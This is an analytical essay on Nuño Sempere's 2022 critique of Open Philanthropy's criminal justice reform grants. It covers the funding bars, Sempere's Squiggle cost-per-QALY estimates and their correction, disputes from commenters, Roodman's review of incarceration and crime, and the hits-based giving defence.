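# Nuño Sempere's 2022 critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice reform grants

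## The grant programme and the standard it was held to

Between 2013 and 2021, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the United States, mostly to groups trying to reduce the number of people in prisons and jails. Nuño Sempere argued in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (June 2022) that this was probably a poor use of the money from a utilitarian point of view, and that Open Philanthropy could have realised it earlier. He compared the grants with charities that prevent malaria or give cash to very poor households, and estimated that the reform grants did distinctly less good per dollar.

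Sempere wrote the critique as a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops Squiggle, a programming language for estimates that use ranges of probability instead of single numbers. Open Philanthropy staff read the draft before he published it. He headed the piece with the warning "Dwelling on the negatives" and said that he still thought Open Philanthropy was one of the best philanthropic organisations around. His "best guess" was that the grants were suboptimal, and he was "fairly sure" that Open Philanthropy could have noticed sooner that the area was unpromising. It is a little odd that he was more confident in the second claim, since Open Philanthropy could only have noticed this if it was true.

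Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, began as a project inside GiveWell. Most of the money it gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. GiveWell researches charities and recommends the ones it thinks do the most good per dollar, chiefly in global health. It has long recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bednets. Open Philanthropy measured its early grants against GiveDirectly, a charity that gives unconditional cash to people in extreme poverty.

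### How the programme began and what it funded

The case for criminal justice reform rested more on political timing than on the scale of the suffering. In *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2014) reported that several people with policy experience had described a "unique moment" for reform. Governments were short of money, crime was low, and conservatives were taking up an issue long associated with progressives. Karnofsky conceded that some other causes had higher humanitarian stakes and that others had fewer donors, though they generally lacked the same window of opportunity.

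The longer report behind his post, Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014), reported that about 2.2 million people were incarcerated, about 1.5 million in state and federal prisons and the rest in local jails. More than two dozen states had passed reform packages since 2007. Based on those states' claims, staff guessed that cutting prison populations by 10 percent without reducing public safety was a reasonable near-term goal. They were "very uncertain" how much humanitarian good a given sum would do.

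By November 2014 Open Philanthropy staff were considering a budget of $5 million to $30 million a year. Their planning paper, *Criminal justice reform* (2014), divided the programme into work on prosecutors, institution building, campaigns against mass incarceration and research on crime prevention. Staff also warned that a large fall in incarceration would probably raise crime somewhat if nothing else changed, and that it was very unclear whether any outside funder could alter how prosecutors behave.

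In June 2015, *Incoming Program Officer for Criminal Justice Reform* (Karnofsky, 2015) announced that Chloe Cockburn would lead the programme. She came from the American Civil Liberties Union, where she headed the national office's support for state affiliates in its campaign to end mass incarceration. She was Open Philanthropy's first senior staff member dedicated to a single cause, and was to recommend at least $5 million of grants a year. GiveWell acknowledged in *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer* that later grants would rest heavily on a bet on her judgement. Her managers planned to spot-check her reasoning rather than verify every part of the case for a grant, and to ask fewer critical questions as they came to trust her.

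They listed their reservations in order of importance. They had little evidence of her political savvy and strategic judgement. They weren't certain that her goals matched theirs, and thought a literature review then under way might lead them to believe in a stronger link between incarceration and public safety than she did. Their last reservation was that she was probably less quantitatively inclined than most GiveWell employees, which they called "only a minor concern". With hindsight, Sempere thought it plausible that this trait contributed to comparatively weak grants.

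Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform Strategy*, last updated in December 2019, sets out Cockburn's approach. The programme measured success by reductions in incarceration. She judged that even the best state legislation was unlikely to cut a state's incarceration by more than 25 percent over ten years, and that larger cuts would require a change in what the public would tolerate. So alongside groups pressing for changes in state law, such as the Alliance for Safety and Justice, she funded organisations of formerly incarcerated people, crime survivors and prisoners' families. She put a lot of emphasis on prosecutors, through groups such as Fair and Just Prosecution and Color of Change, and supported restorative justice projects as an alternative to prison. The plan excluded police reform, the death penalty, prison conditions and most services for people leaving prison.

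Many of the grants were general support, which recipients could spend as they chose. Cockburn's team reasoned that conditions change, and that officials who lose one tool of enforcement often switch to another. Such grants are hard to value in advance because the funder does not know which policy the money will support. Grant sizes varied widely. The Photo Patch Foundation received $10,000, and the Alliance for Safety and Justice received $10 million in 2019 alone.

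### How much money

Published totals for the programme differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because only some include the grant to Just Impact. Open Philanthropy gave the departing team about $50 million to start Just Impact as an independent organisation when it closed the programme in November 2021. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, put the programme's grants at "more than $130 million over six years" and announced the $50 million separately. Sempere's total of $199,574,123 covers all grants from 2013 to 2021, including the one to Just Impact. A later outside count, which excluded that grant, came to $151,011,123 across 395 grants.

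Adding the $50 million seed grant to the later count gives $201 million, within one percent of Sempere's total. The official figure is harder to reconcile with these, though it is given as "more than" the stated amount, and its six-year span probably excludes grants made before Cockburn arrived. Open Philanthropy's website also showed $138.8 million when Sempere was writing, which he took to be out of date. Since an update in May 2024, Open Philanthropy has listed the seed grant at $52 million. A fair reading of these figures is that about $150 million went to ordinary grantmaking and $50 million to the exit, so a quarter of the $200 million in Sempere's headline paid for the programme's work after it left Open Philanthropy.

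### The 100x bar

From 2015, Open Philanthropy wanted any grant to do more good than giving the same sum to GiveDirectly's recipients. Cash transfers could absorb very large amounts in any year, so they were a better use of money than a grant that did less good per dollar. It was difficult to compare cash for a poor household with, say, a policy campaign in Ohio. Alexander Berger explained the method in July 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*.

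The method starts by assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. If a person's income is *y*, their utility is ln *y*, and one extra dollar adds about 1/*y*. A dollar is then worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. Doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of utility, ln 2.

GiveDirectly's recipients lived on about $0.79 a day, or $290 a year, while the average income in the United States was more than $34,000 per person. A gift of $34,000 could double one average American's income for a year. If the gift were sent through GiveDirectly, with roughly 10 percent going to overhead, it could double the incomes of about 106 people. Berger rounded this to 100.

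A dollar for an average American counts as 1x. Cash to the very poor is therefore worth about 100x, so a campaign that costs $1 million has to raise American incomes by $100 million to match the value of giving that sum to the very poor. The 100x figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In *Technical Updates to Our Global Health and Wellbeing Cause Prioritization Framework*, Favaloro and Berger (2021) defined the reference person as someone earning $50,000 a year. With recipients still on $290, the arithmetic above would give about 155x. Berger also acknowledged credible arguments that a logarithmic curve gives too much, or too little, weight to high incomes.

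Benefits other than income need a dollar value before they can go on the same scale. Health economists often measure them in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is one year of life in full health. Open Philanthropy used a similar unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which counts healthy years lost, and until late 2021 it valued averting one DALY at $50,000. A charity that saved a healthy year of life for $500 therefore scored 100x, and one that did it for $50 scored 1,000x. Sempere's critique uses QALYs, but it allows for the possibility that a year in prison is worse than a year of not being alive. Averting a year in prison could then gain several QALYs, whereas on the ordinary scale sparing someone a bad year gains at most one.

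### From 100x to 1,000x

Open Philanthropy set a low bar in 2015 because it worried that better options would run out. Apart from GiveDirectly, GiveWell then recommended three charities, which it thought were 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash. They could use about $145 million more in the short term, while Open Philanthropy had billions to give. By the end of 2018 the list had grown to seven charities at roughly 5 to 15 times cash, with room for $290 million, and the best unfilled funding gap was about 8 times as cost-effective as cash.

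That changed what Open Philanthropy gave up by spending a dollar on American policy. If the dollar could instead do 8 times as much good as cash transfers, and cash transfers were worth 100x, the alternative was worth about 800x. Berger gave a range of 500x to 1,500x and rounded it to 1,000x. The new bar was tentative, and he wrote that Open Philanthropy planned no rapid changes to its grantmaking while it considered the question.

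The bar later rose to about 2,000x, and Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a return to about 1,000x. This isn't quite the same standard as the old 1,000x, because Favaloro and Berger doubled the value of a healthy life year to $100,000 in 2021. A 1,000x grant now has to save a healthy life year for $100, compared with $50 in 2019.

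### What the bar meant for a year in prison

The criminal justice programme had its own version of the test, which Open Philanthropy published with the strategy. Staff estimated how many years of incarceration a grant would avert, valuing each averted year at $50,000 for prison or $100,000 for jail. They divided the total by 100, the minimum return, and discounted the result for the chance that the plan would fail, doubts about whether the grantee had caused the change, and credit due to others. A grant passed if the remaining amount was larger than the grant itself. Staff applied the formula where they could and accepted that it did not suit some grants.

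Before discounts, the most that the programme could pay follows directly:

| | Value placed on one year averted | Most it could pay at 100x | Most it could pay at 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | $50,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Jail | $100,000 | $1,000 | $100 |

Suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of keeping 5,000 people out of prison for two years each. The expected gain is 1,000 prison years, worth $50 million on this valuation. The campaign would merit a grant of up to $500,000 at a 100x bar, but only $50,000 at 1,000x, which would barely pay for one organiser. The maximum grant falls for the same campaign because GiveWell has found better uses for the money.

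The assessment depends heavily on the $50,000 that Open Philanthropy assigned to averting a year in prison. At the time, it put the same value on a year of healthy life, and twice as much on averting a year in jail. These values are generous if they cover only the prisoner's suffering, though an empty cell also saves public money. Cockburn thought the jail figure was too low. In a 2020 interview that Sempere quotes, she said that an empty jail bed could be worth $250,000 a year. Using the official values, and "with a lot of hedging", she estimated the programme at around 250x, compared with about 1,000x for GiveWell. That corresponds to averting a prison year for $200, which easily met the old bar but was four times the most the new one allowed. She believed that the true figure was closer to 1,000x than she had been able to show.

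### The 2019 review of 33 grants

Open Philanthropy calls such rough estimates of a grant's expected value back-of-the-envelope calculations. The staff member proposing a grant makes one before anyone approves it. Berger reviewed these calculations for his July 2019 post. Open Philanthropy had made roughly 300 grants since 2015, worth almost $200 million, in criminal justice, immigration, land use, macroeconomic policy and scientific research. Among the largest, he found 33, worth $73 million in total, for which the investigator had made such a calculation.

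All 33 grants came out at 100x or better, but this is weak evidence of quality because 100x was the pass mark and staff mostly made estimates for grants they already wanted to make. Only eight grants, worth about $32 million, reached 1,000x. More than half of that money was a single science grant to Target Malaria, a research project on genetically modified mosquitoes. The other seven totalled less than $16 million, or not much more than a fifth of the money reviewed. Berger did not break the results down by programme, so it is unclear how many criminal justice grants reached 1,000x. Few grants in American policy or science did, even by the estimates of the people who favoured them.

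Berger thought those estimates were probably too high, partly because programme officers, himself included, tend to be optimistic about grants they are already inclined to recommend. He did not suppose that anyone meant to manipulate the figures. Many of the calculations also left out standard adjustments for diminishing returns to a grantee's funding, for benefits that are years away, and for the chance that the research behind a policy would fail to replicate, all of which would have lowered the estimates. They used contested inputs without scrutiny, including the cost of a year in prison and the probability that a grantee's work would change a law. GiveWell handled such matters far more carefully in its models. Berger concluded that better calculations would more likely than not make the grants look even weaker compared with GiveWell's top charities, but he allowed that the estimates could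 instead be too low, especially if reform in a few places led others to follow.

He published this more than two years before the programme closed. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky still listed criminal justice reform among the major focus areas and expected to keep making grants in it. Sempere estimates that about half of the $200 million came after the July 2019 post, and his criticism that Open Philanthropy moved too slowly is based largely on that half.

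## How Sempere estimated the cost of the benefits, and how far the estimate holds

Many of the largest grants aimed to change the whole system, and Sempere found it extremely hard to value any one of them. He instead estimated the cost per QALY of an imaginary national campaign that would cost 10 to 100 times what Open Philanthropy had spent and might cut incarceration by 25 to 75 percent. He chose the inputs by his own judgement and considered them optimistic. He counted only the direct effects on prisoners and charity recipients, leaving out effects on their families and communities.

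### The systemic-change model

Each input is a range. In Squiggle, "1 to 10 percent" means a lognormal distribution in which the value has a 90 percent chance of falling between the two numbers, according to the *Squiggle Functions Reference*. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell curve. The median is the square root of the product of the range's ends, which is about 3.2 percent for 1 to 10 percent, while a simple average of the ends would be 5.5 percent.

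| Input | Range | Midpoint | Share of the uncertainty in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in prison and jail | 1.5 to 2.5 million | 1.94 million | 1% |
| Reduction if the campaign succeeds | 25 to 75% | 43% | 4% |
| QALYs lost per year in prison | 0.2 to 6 | 1.1 | 39% |
| Years by which reform comes sooner | 5 to 50 | 15.8 | 18% |
| Chance of success | 1 to 10% | 3.2% | 18% |
| Share of the credit due to the funding | 50 to 100% | 71% | 2% |
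| Cost | $2 to 20 billion | $6.3 billion | 18% |

The first six midpoints multiply to about 325,000 QALYs. Dividing $6.3 billion by that gives a median of roughly $19,500 per QALY.

The spread can be worked out by hand too, because the variances of the logarithms add up. For a range from *a* to *b*, the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(*b*/*a*)/3.29. The squares of these for all seven inputs add up to 2.72, which makes the standard deviation of the result 1.65. The 90 percent interval then runs from a fifteenth of the median to fifteen times the median, or from $1,300 to $290,000. (Sempere's blog calls this a 95 percent interval in places, but 90 percent is correct.)

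The largest source of uncertainty is how bad a year in prison is. A value of 0.2 means that life in prison is 80 percent as good as life outside, while 6 means that a year in prison is five times as bad as an ordinary year is good. More than half of the distribution lies above 1, so in the model, prison is more likely than not to be worse than not being alive. This assumption is generous to a programme that keeps people out of prison.

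### The correction of June 2022

Sempere's first headline figure was $76,000 per QALY, which he got by dividing cost by QALYs in each simulated case and averaging the results. Commenters objected that this was the wrong average, and on 22 June 2022 he added a note giving $8,160, the average cost divided by the average number of QALYs. The note also gave a third figure of about $5,000, the inverse of the average QALYs per dollar.

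*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* (2022) illustrates the error with a project that costs $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. On average it saves 100 lives, so a funder backing many such projects pays about $100 per life. But the three possible costs per life are $10,000, $100 and about $50, which average almost $3,400. Nearly all of that average comes from the projects that save one life, although they receive only a third of the money.

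All three of Sempere's figures come from the same distribution. If a lognormal quantity has median *m* and its logarithm has variance *s*², its mean is *m* × e^(*s*²/2). Its reciprocal is also lognormal with the same *s*², as *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* explains, so averaging the reciprocal and inverting the result gives *m* × e^(−*s*²/2). With *m* at $19,500 and *s*² at 2.72, the factor e^(*s*²/2) is 3.9. Multiplying the median by 3.9 gives $76,000, and dividing it by 3.9 gives $5,000. The $8,160 figure falls between $5,000 and the median because averaging cost separately removes part of the effect of the spread in cost.

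There is a reasonable case for the lowest figure. The 2022 post recommended dividing the averages, but its author changed position in late 2023, arguing that funders usually give a fixed sum and don't pay whatever a project turns out to cost. A fixed sum buys more when the work proves cheap, and QALYs per dollar captures this. I am less sure of this argument for a national campaign, where a tenth of the budget may buy much less than a tenth of the result. In any case, the gap between $5,000 and $8,160 is small compared with the doubts about the inputs. Sempere recommended looking at the intervals instead of the means.

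### Rikers Island, cash and bednets

Sempere built a second model for a more promising type of grant, the campaign to close the Rikers Island jail complex in New York. He assumed that the campaign would affect 5,000 to 10,000 people, have a 7 to 50 percent chance of success and cost $5 million to $15 million. For GiveDirectly, he used a colleague's estimate that doubling one person's consumption for a year costs about $120 to $960, and counted each doubling as 0.2 to 1.3 QALYs. For the Against Malaria Foundation, he assumed that saving a life costs $3,000 to $10,000 and adds 30 to 70 years of life.

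| | 90 percent interval per QALY | Average cost over average QALYs | Relative to the malaria charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic change | $1,300 to $290,000 | $8,160 | 33 times the cost |
| Closing Rikers | $200 to $19,000 | $837 | 3.4 times |
| GiveDirectly | $160 to $2,700 | $690 | 2.8 times |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $90 to $800 | $245 | 1 |

The correction mattered most for Rikers. On the original averages, it cost $5,000 per QALY, more than five times the $900 for cash transfers. On the corrected averages, it costs about a fifth more than cash transfers, a difference well within the error of either estimate. The verdict on systemic change still holds, because its interval does not overlap with the malaria charity's, and Sempere's inputs give it a less than 1 percent chance of being the cheaper of the two. That probability reflects only the uncertainty he put into the ranges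 and doesn't account for the possibility that he chose the wrong ones.

If anything, Sempere's estimate was unfavourable to bednets. He counted each year of a saved life as 0.2 to 1 QALY, and wrote in the code that he was unsure about this range. Counting each year as a full QALY would halve the cost per QALY to about $124.

The Rikers ratio of 3.4 is close to the factor of four between Cockburn's 250x for her programme and her 1,000x for GiveWell, but only because Sempere was more pessimistic about both criminal justice reform and malaria, by similar factors. Under the official values, 250x means averting a year in jail for $400, while Sempere's Rikers model implies nearly $1,600. His malaria figure is about five times the $50 that 1,000x implied.

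### Disputes over the inputs

Ozzie Gooen, Sempere's colleague at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, commented under the post that other smart people might well come up with fairly different numbers, and several commenters did. One, a volunteer in criminal justice reform who disclosed significant funding from Open Philanthropy, thought the organisation would originally have expected a campaign to cost $500 million to $5 billion and have a 5 to 50 percent chance of success. These figures make the campaign four times cheaper and five times more likely to succeed than in Sempere's estimate, which cuts the cost per QALY twentyfold, from $8,160 to about $400. Systemic reform would then be more cost-effective than GiveDirectly and within a factor of two of the malaria charity.

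The commenter's main evidence was that the US incarceration rate fell by 20 percent between 2008 and 2019. Sempere replied that what matters is how much further it fell because of the funding. If it would have fallen by 20 percent anyway, the money achieved nothing. He is right, and the decline began years before the programme did. The commenter then tried to account for this by assuming that advocacy causes half of policy change, that Open Philanthropy funded a quarter of the field, and that a further 20 percent fall had a 50 percent chance of happening. Together, these assumptions give a 6.25 percent chance that the programme's money would cause such a fall. At $25 million a year for ten years, the estimated cost is $1,000 per QALY, still about four times the malaria figure.

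Another commenter, who estimated the impact of policy campaigns for Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps found new charities, thought Sempere's costs were extraordinarily high. Charity Entrepreneurship estimated that a new charity would cost around $1 million to $1.5 million and have a 10 to 50 percent chance of achieving a policy change. Some existing groups, such as the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, seemed to be winning changes for about $50,000 each. Sempere's systemic campaign was four or five orders of magnitude more expensive.

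Sempere attributed most of the difference to how the policies were chosen and how hard they are to win. Charity Entrepreneurship chooses the ideas that look easiest to win from a large pool, such as a tobacco tax in a small country. Criminal justice reform in America is harder because prisoners are unpopular, many voters like harsh sentences, and politics is expensive. He thought these differences could quite quickly add up to five orders of magnitude. The comparison is also uneven, because one "policy change" may be a single regulation, whereas a national cut of 25 to 75 percent would need new laws or practices in most states.

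The same commenter thought Rikers was the better guide, since a good team could keep finding campaigns like it. Sempere found that plausible in principle. But after going through the grants, he concluded that few had such a clear route to results and that a large share looked more like his systemic model. I think the disagreement depends mainly on what share of the money went to campaigns like Rikers. If half went to campaigns as good as Rikers and half to systemic work, the average cost would be about $1,500 per QALY. If only a quarter went to such campaigns, it would be about $2,600.

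Funding the effort to close Rikers may have been more cost-effective than Sempere's model suggests. In the same exchange, he wrote that he would now put the chance of closure by 2027 at 20 to 70 percent. Changing only that estimate lowers the cost from $837 to about $465, below his figure for cash.

Sempere also linked to a model of a smaller campaign, with a 10 to 50 percent chance of cutting incarceration by 1 to 20 percent for $200 million to $2 billion. Its inputs give about $1,740 per QALY, nearly five times better than the headline estimate. He presented it as a look at "more marginal impact", but when a reader asked in 2023 what made it more marginal, he answered that nothing did and that he could not find the original. The comparison still shows that the estimate depends heavily on how ambitious and how winnable the assumed campaign is.

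A more technical objection was that cost and chance of success are not independent, since spending more should improve a campaign's chances. Squiggle draws the two separately, so some simulated campaigns spend $2 billion and have a 10 percent chance while others spend $20 billion and have a 1 percent chance. If cost and chance of success instead rise together exactly, the median stays the same, the interval narrows to about $2,200 to $170,000, and the $5,000 figure rises to $8,160, because no simulated campaign combines a low cost with a high chance of success. The commenter also pointed out that a smaller reduction in prison numbers should be easier to achieve. Linking those two inputs would lower the average number of QALYs further. The objection is sound, but neither correction helps the case for the grants.

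### Savings, reoffending and backlash

The main model leaves out the money governments save when fewer people are in prison, what people spared prison time could earn, any crimes they commit, and the harm from political backlash. Sempere considered the omission of prison costs and reoffending among the weakest aspects of his estimate. He included rough code for both in an appendix but gave no results.

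Sempere's code puts the saving from each averted year of prison at $14,000 to $70,000, about $35,000 on average, and converts it at $50,000 per QALY. This adds 0.7 QALYs to the model's average of 1.9 for an averted prison year. For crime, the code multiplies a 30 to 70 percent chance of reoffending by a cost of $1,000 to $50,000 per offence, which gives an average loss of about $6,800, or 0.14 QALYs.

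Sempere's calculation understates the loss from crime because it omits an input he defined, the number of offences a person commits before the police catch them again, which he set at 1 to 10. Including it raises the average loss about fourfold, to $27,000 or 0.55 QALYs. The savings still slightly exceed the cost of crime, and counting both improves the result by less than a tenth.

Another flaw is that the code discards every simulated case in which crime outweighs the benefits, because such cases produce a negative cost per QALY and make the division unstable. This removes roughly 1 percent of cases as the code is written, and would remove about 8 percent if it included the repeat offences. The figures above avoid this problem by subtracting the losses before averaging. The appendix also omits the discount for shared credit, which makes reform look almost 40 percent better than in the main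 model.

Backlash could matter more. In reply to a commenter who expected harmful side effects, Sempere calculated that a 25 percent chance of equally large harm would roughly halve the expected benefit.

Another commenter cited research in which defendants died at a rate of 230 per 100,000 a year while in prison, compared with 587 for similar defendants who stayed free. The difference was mainly due to fewer deaths from homicide, overdose or suicide. If each death prevented adds 40 years of life, a year in prison adds about 0.14 years on average. Sempere expected this to change his estimate only slightly, since most prisoners would rather be free despite the risk.

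### Whether releasing prisoners raises crime

At about the time Open Philanthropy hired Cockburn, it asked David Roodman, a researcher on its staff, to find out whether reducing incarceration would increase crime. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reviewed three dozen studies. He obtained or reconstructed the data and code for eight of them, found significant problems in seven, and interpreted four substantially differently. His best estimate was that reducing incarceration would have no net effect on crime outside prison, for changes of the size then typical in American policy.

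Roodman explained the reasoning in a summary, *Reasonable Doubt* (2017), which separates the effects of prison before, during and after a sentence. The threat of a longer sentence deters very little crime. A study of California's "three strikes" law suggested that making sentences 10 percent longer cut crime by 1 percent, and Roodman's reanalysis cast doubt on even that small effect.

Holding people in prison prevents crime while they are there. David Roodman estimated that when California reduced confinement for less serious offences in 2011, each person-year of freedom led to 6.7 more property crimes, including 1.2 vehicle thefts. In a later post for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that the research on this effect had withstood his scrutiny better than the research on deterrence. If prison affected crime only through deterrence and confinement, reform would raise crime.

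Five studies measured, in the same setting, both the crime prison prevented while people were locked up and the crime it added after their release. In four of them, the added crime at least cancelled out the prevented crime. In Washington, DC, for example, drug defendants who happened to come before harsher judges were at least as likely to be rearrested within four years as those who came before more lenient ones, although they had spent more of that time locked up.

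Roodman also built the best case he could against his own conclusion. He accepted, without his corrections, the studies that found some deterrence and those that found less reoffending after longer sentences. On those assumptions, each person-year of prison averted adds crime that costs $22,000 to $92,000. He valued the benefits of averting that year at $92,000, including $50,000 for liberty and $26,000 in taxpayer savings, so even at the top of the range the benefits roughly equal the cost of the added crime. Sempere's appendix estimate, once it includes the repeat offences, is near the low end of Roodman's range.

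Sempere was inclined to disregard the review almost completely when judging systemic reform. Its best evidence comes from natural experiments, such as the random assignment of cases to strict or lenient judges, which detect changes over a few years. He expected lighter sentences to make crime more worthwhile and to spread criminal habits over a generation or so, effects that these studies would miss. He also distrusted the analysis because it involved so many judgement calls, but he admitted that his unfamiliarity with the research was one of the main weaknesses of his post.

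Sempere is right that a finding about small changes can't show what would happen if the country released half its prisoners. It is less clear that this is a reason to expect more crime. One commenter observed that common sense supports both views, since prison also cuts people off from legal work and takes earners away from their families. Sempere had cited San Francisco as a place where lighter punishment raised crime. The same commenter found from the figures that the prosecution rate had dipped in 2020, during the pandemic, and was higher in 2021 than in 2019. Sempere then added "or not" to his example.

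Most of the grants also sought much smaller changes than the one in his main model, and for those Roodman's review is more relevant evidence, at least as the research stood in 2017. The review can also be used to check the whole estimate without the disputed 0.2 to 6 QALYs. In Sempere's systemic model, averting one year in prison costs about $15,300. If averting that year is worth Roodman's full $92,000, with no increase in crime, each dollar returns about $6 of benefit to Americans, or 6x. The same calculation gives about 59x for Rikers. The more optimistic commenter's inputs would raise systemic reform to about 120x, which is above the original 100x bar but far below the later 1,000x bar.

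## Whether hits-based giving or worldview diversification justified the grants

Two of Open Philanthropy's policies allowed it to make grants that looked less cost-effective than malaria prevention. Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes will justify the total spending. Worldview diversification means dividing money among grants favoured by different moral outlooks instead of ranking every grant on one scale. Sempere doubted that either policy fully explained the criminal justice programme, and much of his critique is about other possible explanations.

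### Sempere's guesses about motives

Sempere gathered possible explanations for the grants by talking to people while drafting, and he labelled them speculation. Some are reasons a funder would give openly. Staff may have calculated that the grants met Open Philanthropy's funding bar at the time. A modest sum might have shown whether reform was cheap to achieve, in which case Open Philanthropy could give ten times as much, and it would have given staff practice in funding policy work. Early money might also have bought influence over the attention and donations that criminal justice was going to attract anyway.

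The other explanations are less flattering. Moskovitz and Tuna may have liked the cause because of their politics. Open Philanthropy may have wanted a familiar cause alongside pandemics and the risks of artificial intelligence. The programme may have been a compromise between the funders' fairly conventional morality and strictly maximising expected good, or politics may have biased people's judgement.

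Staff told Sempere that the explanations based on calculations, information and leverage seemed truest. Some outsiders, mostly people who give great weight to the far future, thought politics or appearances were more likely explanations. Sempere came to believe that the leadership had mainly thought in the terms staff described, but that politics and moral compromise had probably limited the options they considered.

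Open Philanthropy's writing from the time partly supports its staff. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), more than five years before Sempere's critique, Karnofsky wrote that it had selected criminal justice reform "largely for its tractability". The essay also gives some support to the suspicion about appearances. Karnofsky noted that some of Open Philanthropy's causes were unconventional and that people had questioned its motives. He thought that adding causes with a more obvious appeal would help the press understand its values, and that this could make a substantial difference to its credibility. But he was describing a side benefit of variety in general, and did not say that this was why Open Philanthropy chose criminal justice.

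The evidence about the funders' politics is weaker. One commenter pointed out that Color of Change also campaigned on net neutrality and diversity in Hollywood, and that another grantee, Mijente, wanted to mobilise Latino voters against Donald Trump. A member of Open Philanthropy's grants team answered that its $2.5 million grant to Color of Change covered only prosecutor reform and work around the film *Just Mercy*. Such restrictions have less effect than they seem to, because a group can move its other money to whatever the grant excludes, and the staff member accepted that this was a reasonable worry. But a funder with no political motive might well have chosen many of the same groups, since much of the organising against incarceration happens on the left. The comment is more relevant to the grants' effectiveness. Sempere guessed in reply that funding groups whose goals differ from the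 funder's could reduce a grant's impact by a factor of 2 to 100.

Open Philanthropy replied that it shouldn't be modelled as a single agent with one utility function. It hires people with different worldviews, they compromise, and earlier decisions create implicit commitments that constrain later ones. Staff thought it would be good if this led readers to trust its decisions less. Sempere had already come to a similar conclusion, writing that he used to think of Open Philanthropy as a unified agent to which he should probably defer. The reply plausibly explains how a weak programme could survive, but it gives no reason to think the grants were good.

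A former contractor, who had worked with the criminal justice team for about four months, objected that the post mixed fair questions about cost-effectiveness with speculative attacks on Cockburn and her colleague. The contractor considered them competent people working in a field that did not meet a 1,000x bar, and would have welcomed a review of the programme's results without guesses about motives. Sempere answered that the team's strengths and flaws mattered more because it controlled millions of dollars. He also thought the estimates were not enough on their own, because readers would assume that Open Philanthropy knew something he did not.

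That last point explains why he looked into motives, but the contractor was right that motives and cost-effectiveness are separate questions, because the cost per QALY doesn't depend on why anyone chose the cause.

### What hits-based giving can and cannot defend

Karnofsky set out the policy in *Hits-based Giving*, an essay Open Philanthropy published in April 2016. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally promising. If the expected value was high enough, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

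Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that such a list may suffer from survivorship bias, since few people remember the gambles that failed. He concluded from these cases that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts or expect to justify every grant in writing. He thought it should find the best-informed person on a subject and leave the strategy largely to them. For criminal justice, he named Cockburn as the person he hoped would determine the work.

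This is a good answer to anyone who objects that the grants were risky or poorly documented, but Sempere's objection was different. His model multiplies the size of the benefit by the chance of achieving it, as Karnofsky's example does, so it applies no extra penalty for risk. A defender of the grants has to argue that the chance of success was higher, the benefit larger or the cost lower than Sempere assumed.

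Even if systemic reform were certain to succeed, it would still cost more per QALY than the malaria charity. Sempere's 1 to 10 percent chance of success averages about 4 percent, and raising it to 100 percent would reduce the average cost from $8,160 to about $330 per QALY, compared with $245 for the malaria charity. A larger effect would help even less, because the model already assumes an average cut in incarceration of about 46 percent, and emptying every prison and jail in the country would only slightly more than double that. The cost of the reform matters most. A campaign like the one to close Rikers is a much better candidate for a hit, since it would match the malaria charity if its average chance of success rose from 22 percent to about 76 percent.

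Open Philanthropy made a version of this argument in the July 2019 post that raised the bar. Weighted by dollars, the 33 rough estimates that Berger reviewed averaged slightly more than 1,000x, although most of the grants fell below it. One or two hits might therefore lift the whole portfolio's average above the bar. But the hits he had in mind were large science grants, and a success in science does not make a prison reform grant any better, so the hits argument has to work for criminal justice reform by itself. Suppose a funder spends $100 million on science at 2,000x and $100 million on policy at 250x. The average is 1,125x, which clears the bar, but moving the policy money to a charity at 1,000x would raise the average to 1,500x.

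### The case for better odds

The main reason to expect better odds was the political climate around 2014, when the network of conservative and libertarian groups funded by the Koch brothers was arguing for shorter sentences and fewer prisoners, which made it easier for Republicans in Congress to negotiate. One commenter remembered Open Philanthropy betting on this political opening as much as on Cockburn, because a small push might have won a large change. If so, a national estimate made in 2022, after the opening had narrowed, is too pessimistic about money spent in 2015. This argument is weaker for the later grants. The same commenter thought that staff could still reasonably have believed victory was close in 2017, after the federal reform of 2018, or during the George Floyd protests of 2020, and that it is very hard to know when to abandon a campaign that has not yet succeeded.

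Another argument is that the programme was building a movement whose returns would come later. A reply published a couple of months after Sempere's critique made this argument and rejected QALYs as the test. It compared the programme with the conservative legal movement, which donors supported for decades before it changed how American courts and law schools worked. Karnofsky had used the same movement as an example of a hit.

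Sempere spent about seven hours sorting 395 of the grants by activity, reform strategy, place and the people they served. Grants to get people out of jail and prison received more money than work Sempere classed as public safety. The largest categories in the first group were general efforts to reduce incarceration ($59 million), holding prosecutors to account ($24 million), sentencing reform ($20 million) and bail reform ($20 million). The public safety money went mainly to alternatives to prison ($41 million), help for people leaving prison ($16 million), support for people affected by incarceration ($14 million) and support for victims of crime ($10 million). More than a third of the money for alternatives went to restorative justice, which mostly happens before anyone files charges and so does little to supervise people after release.

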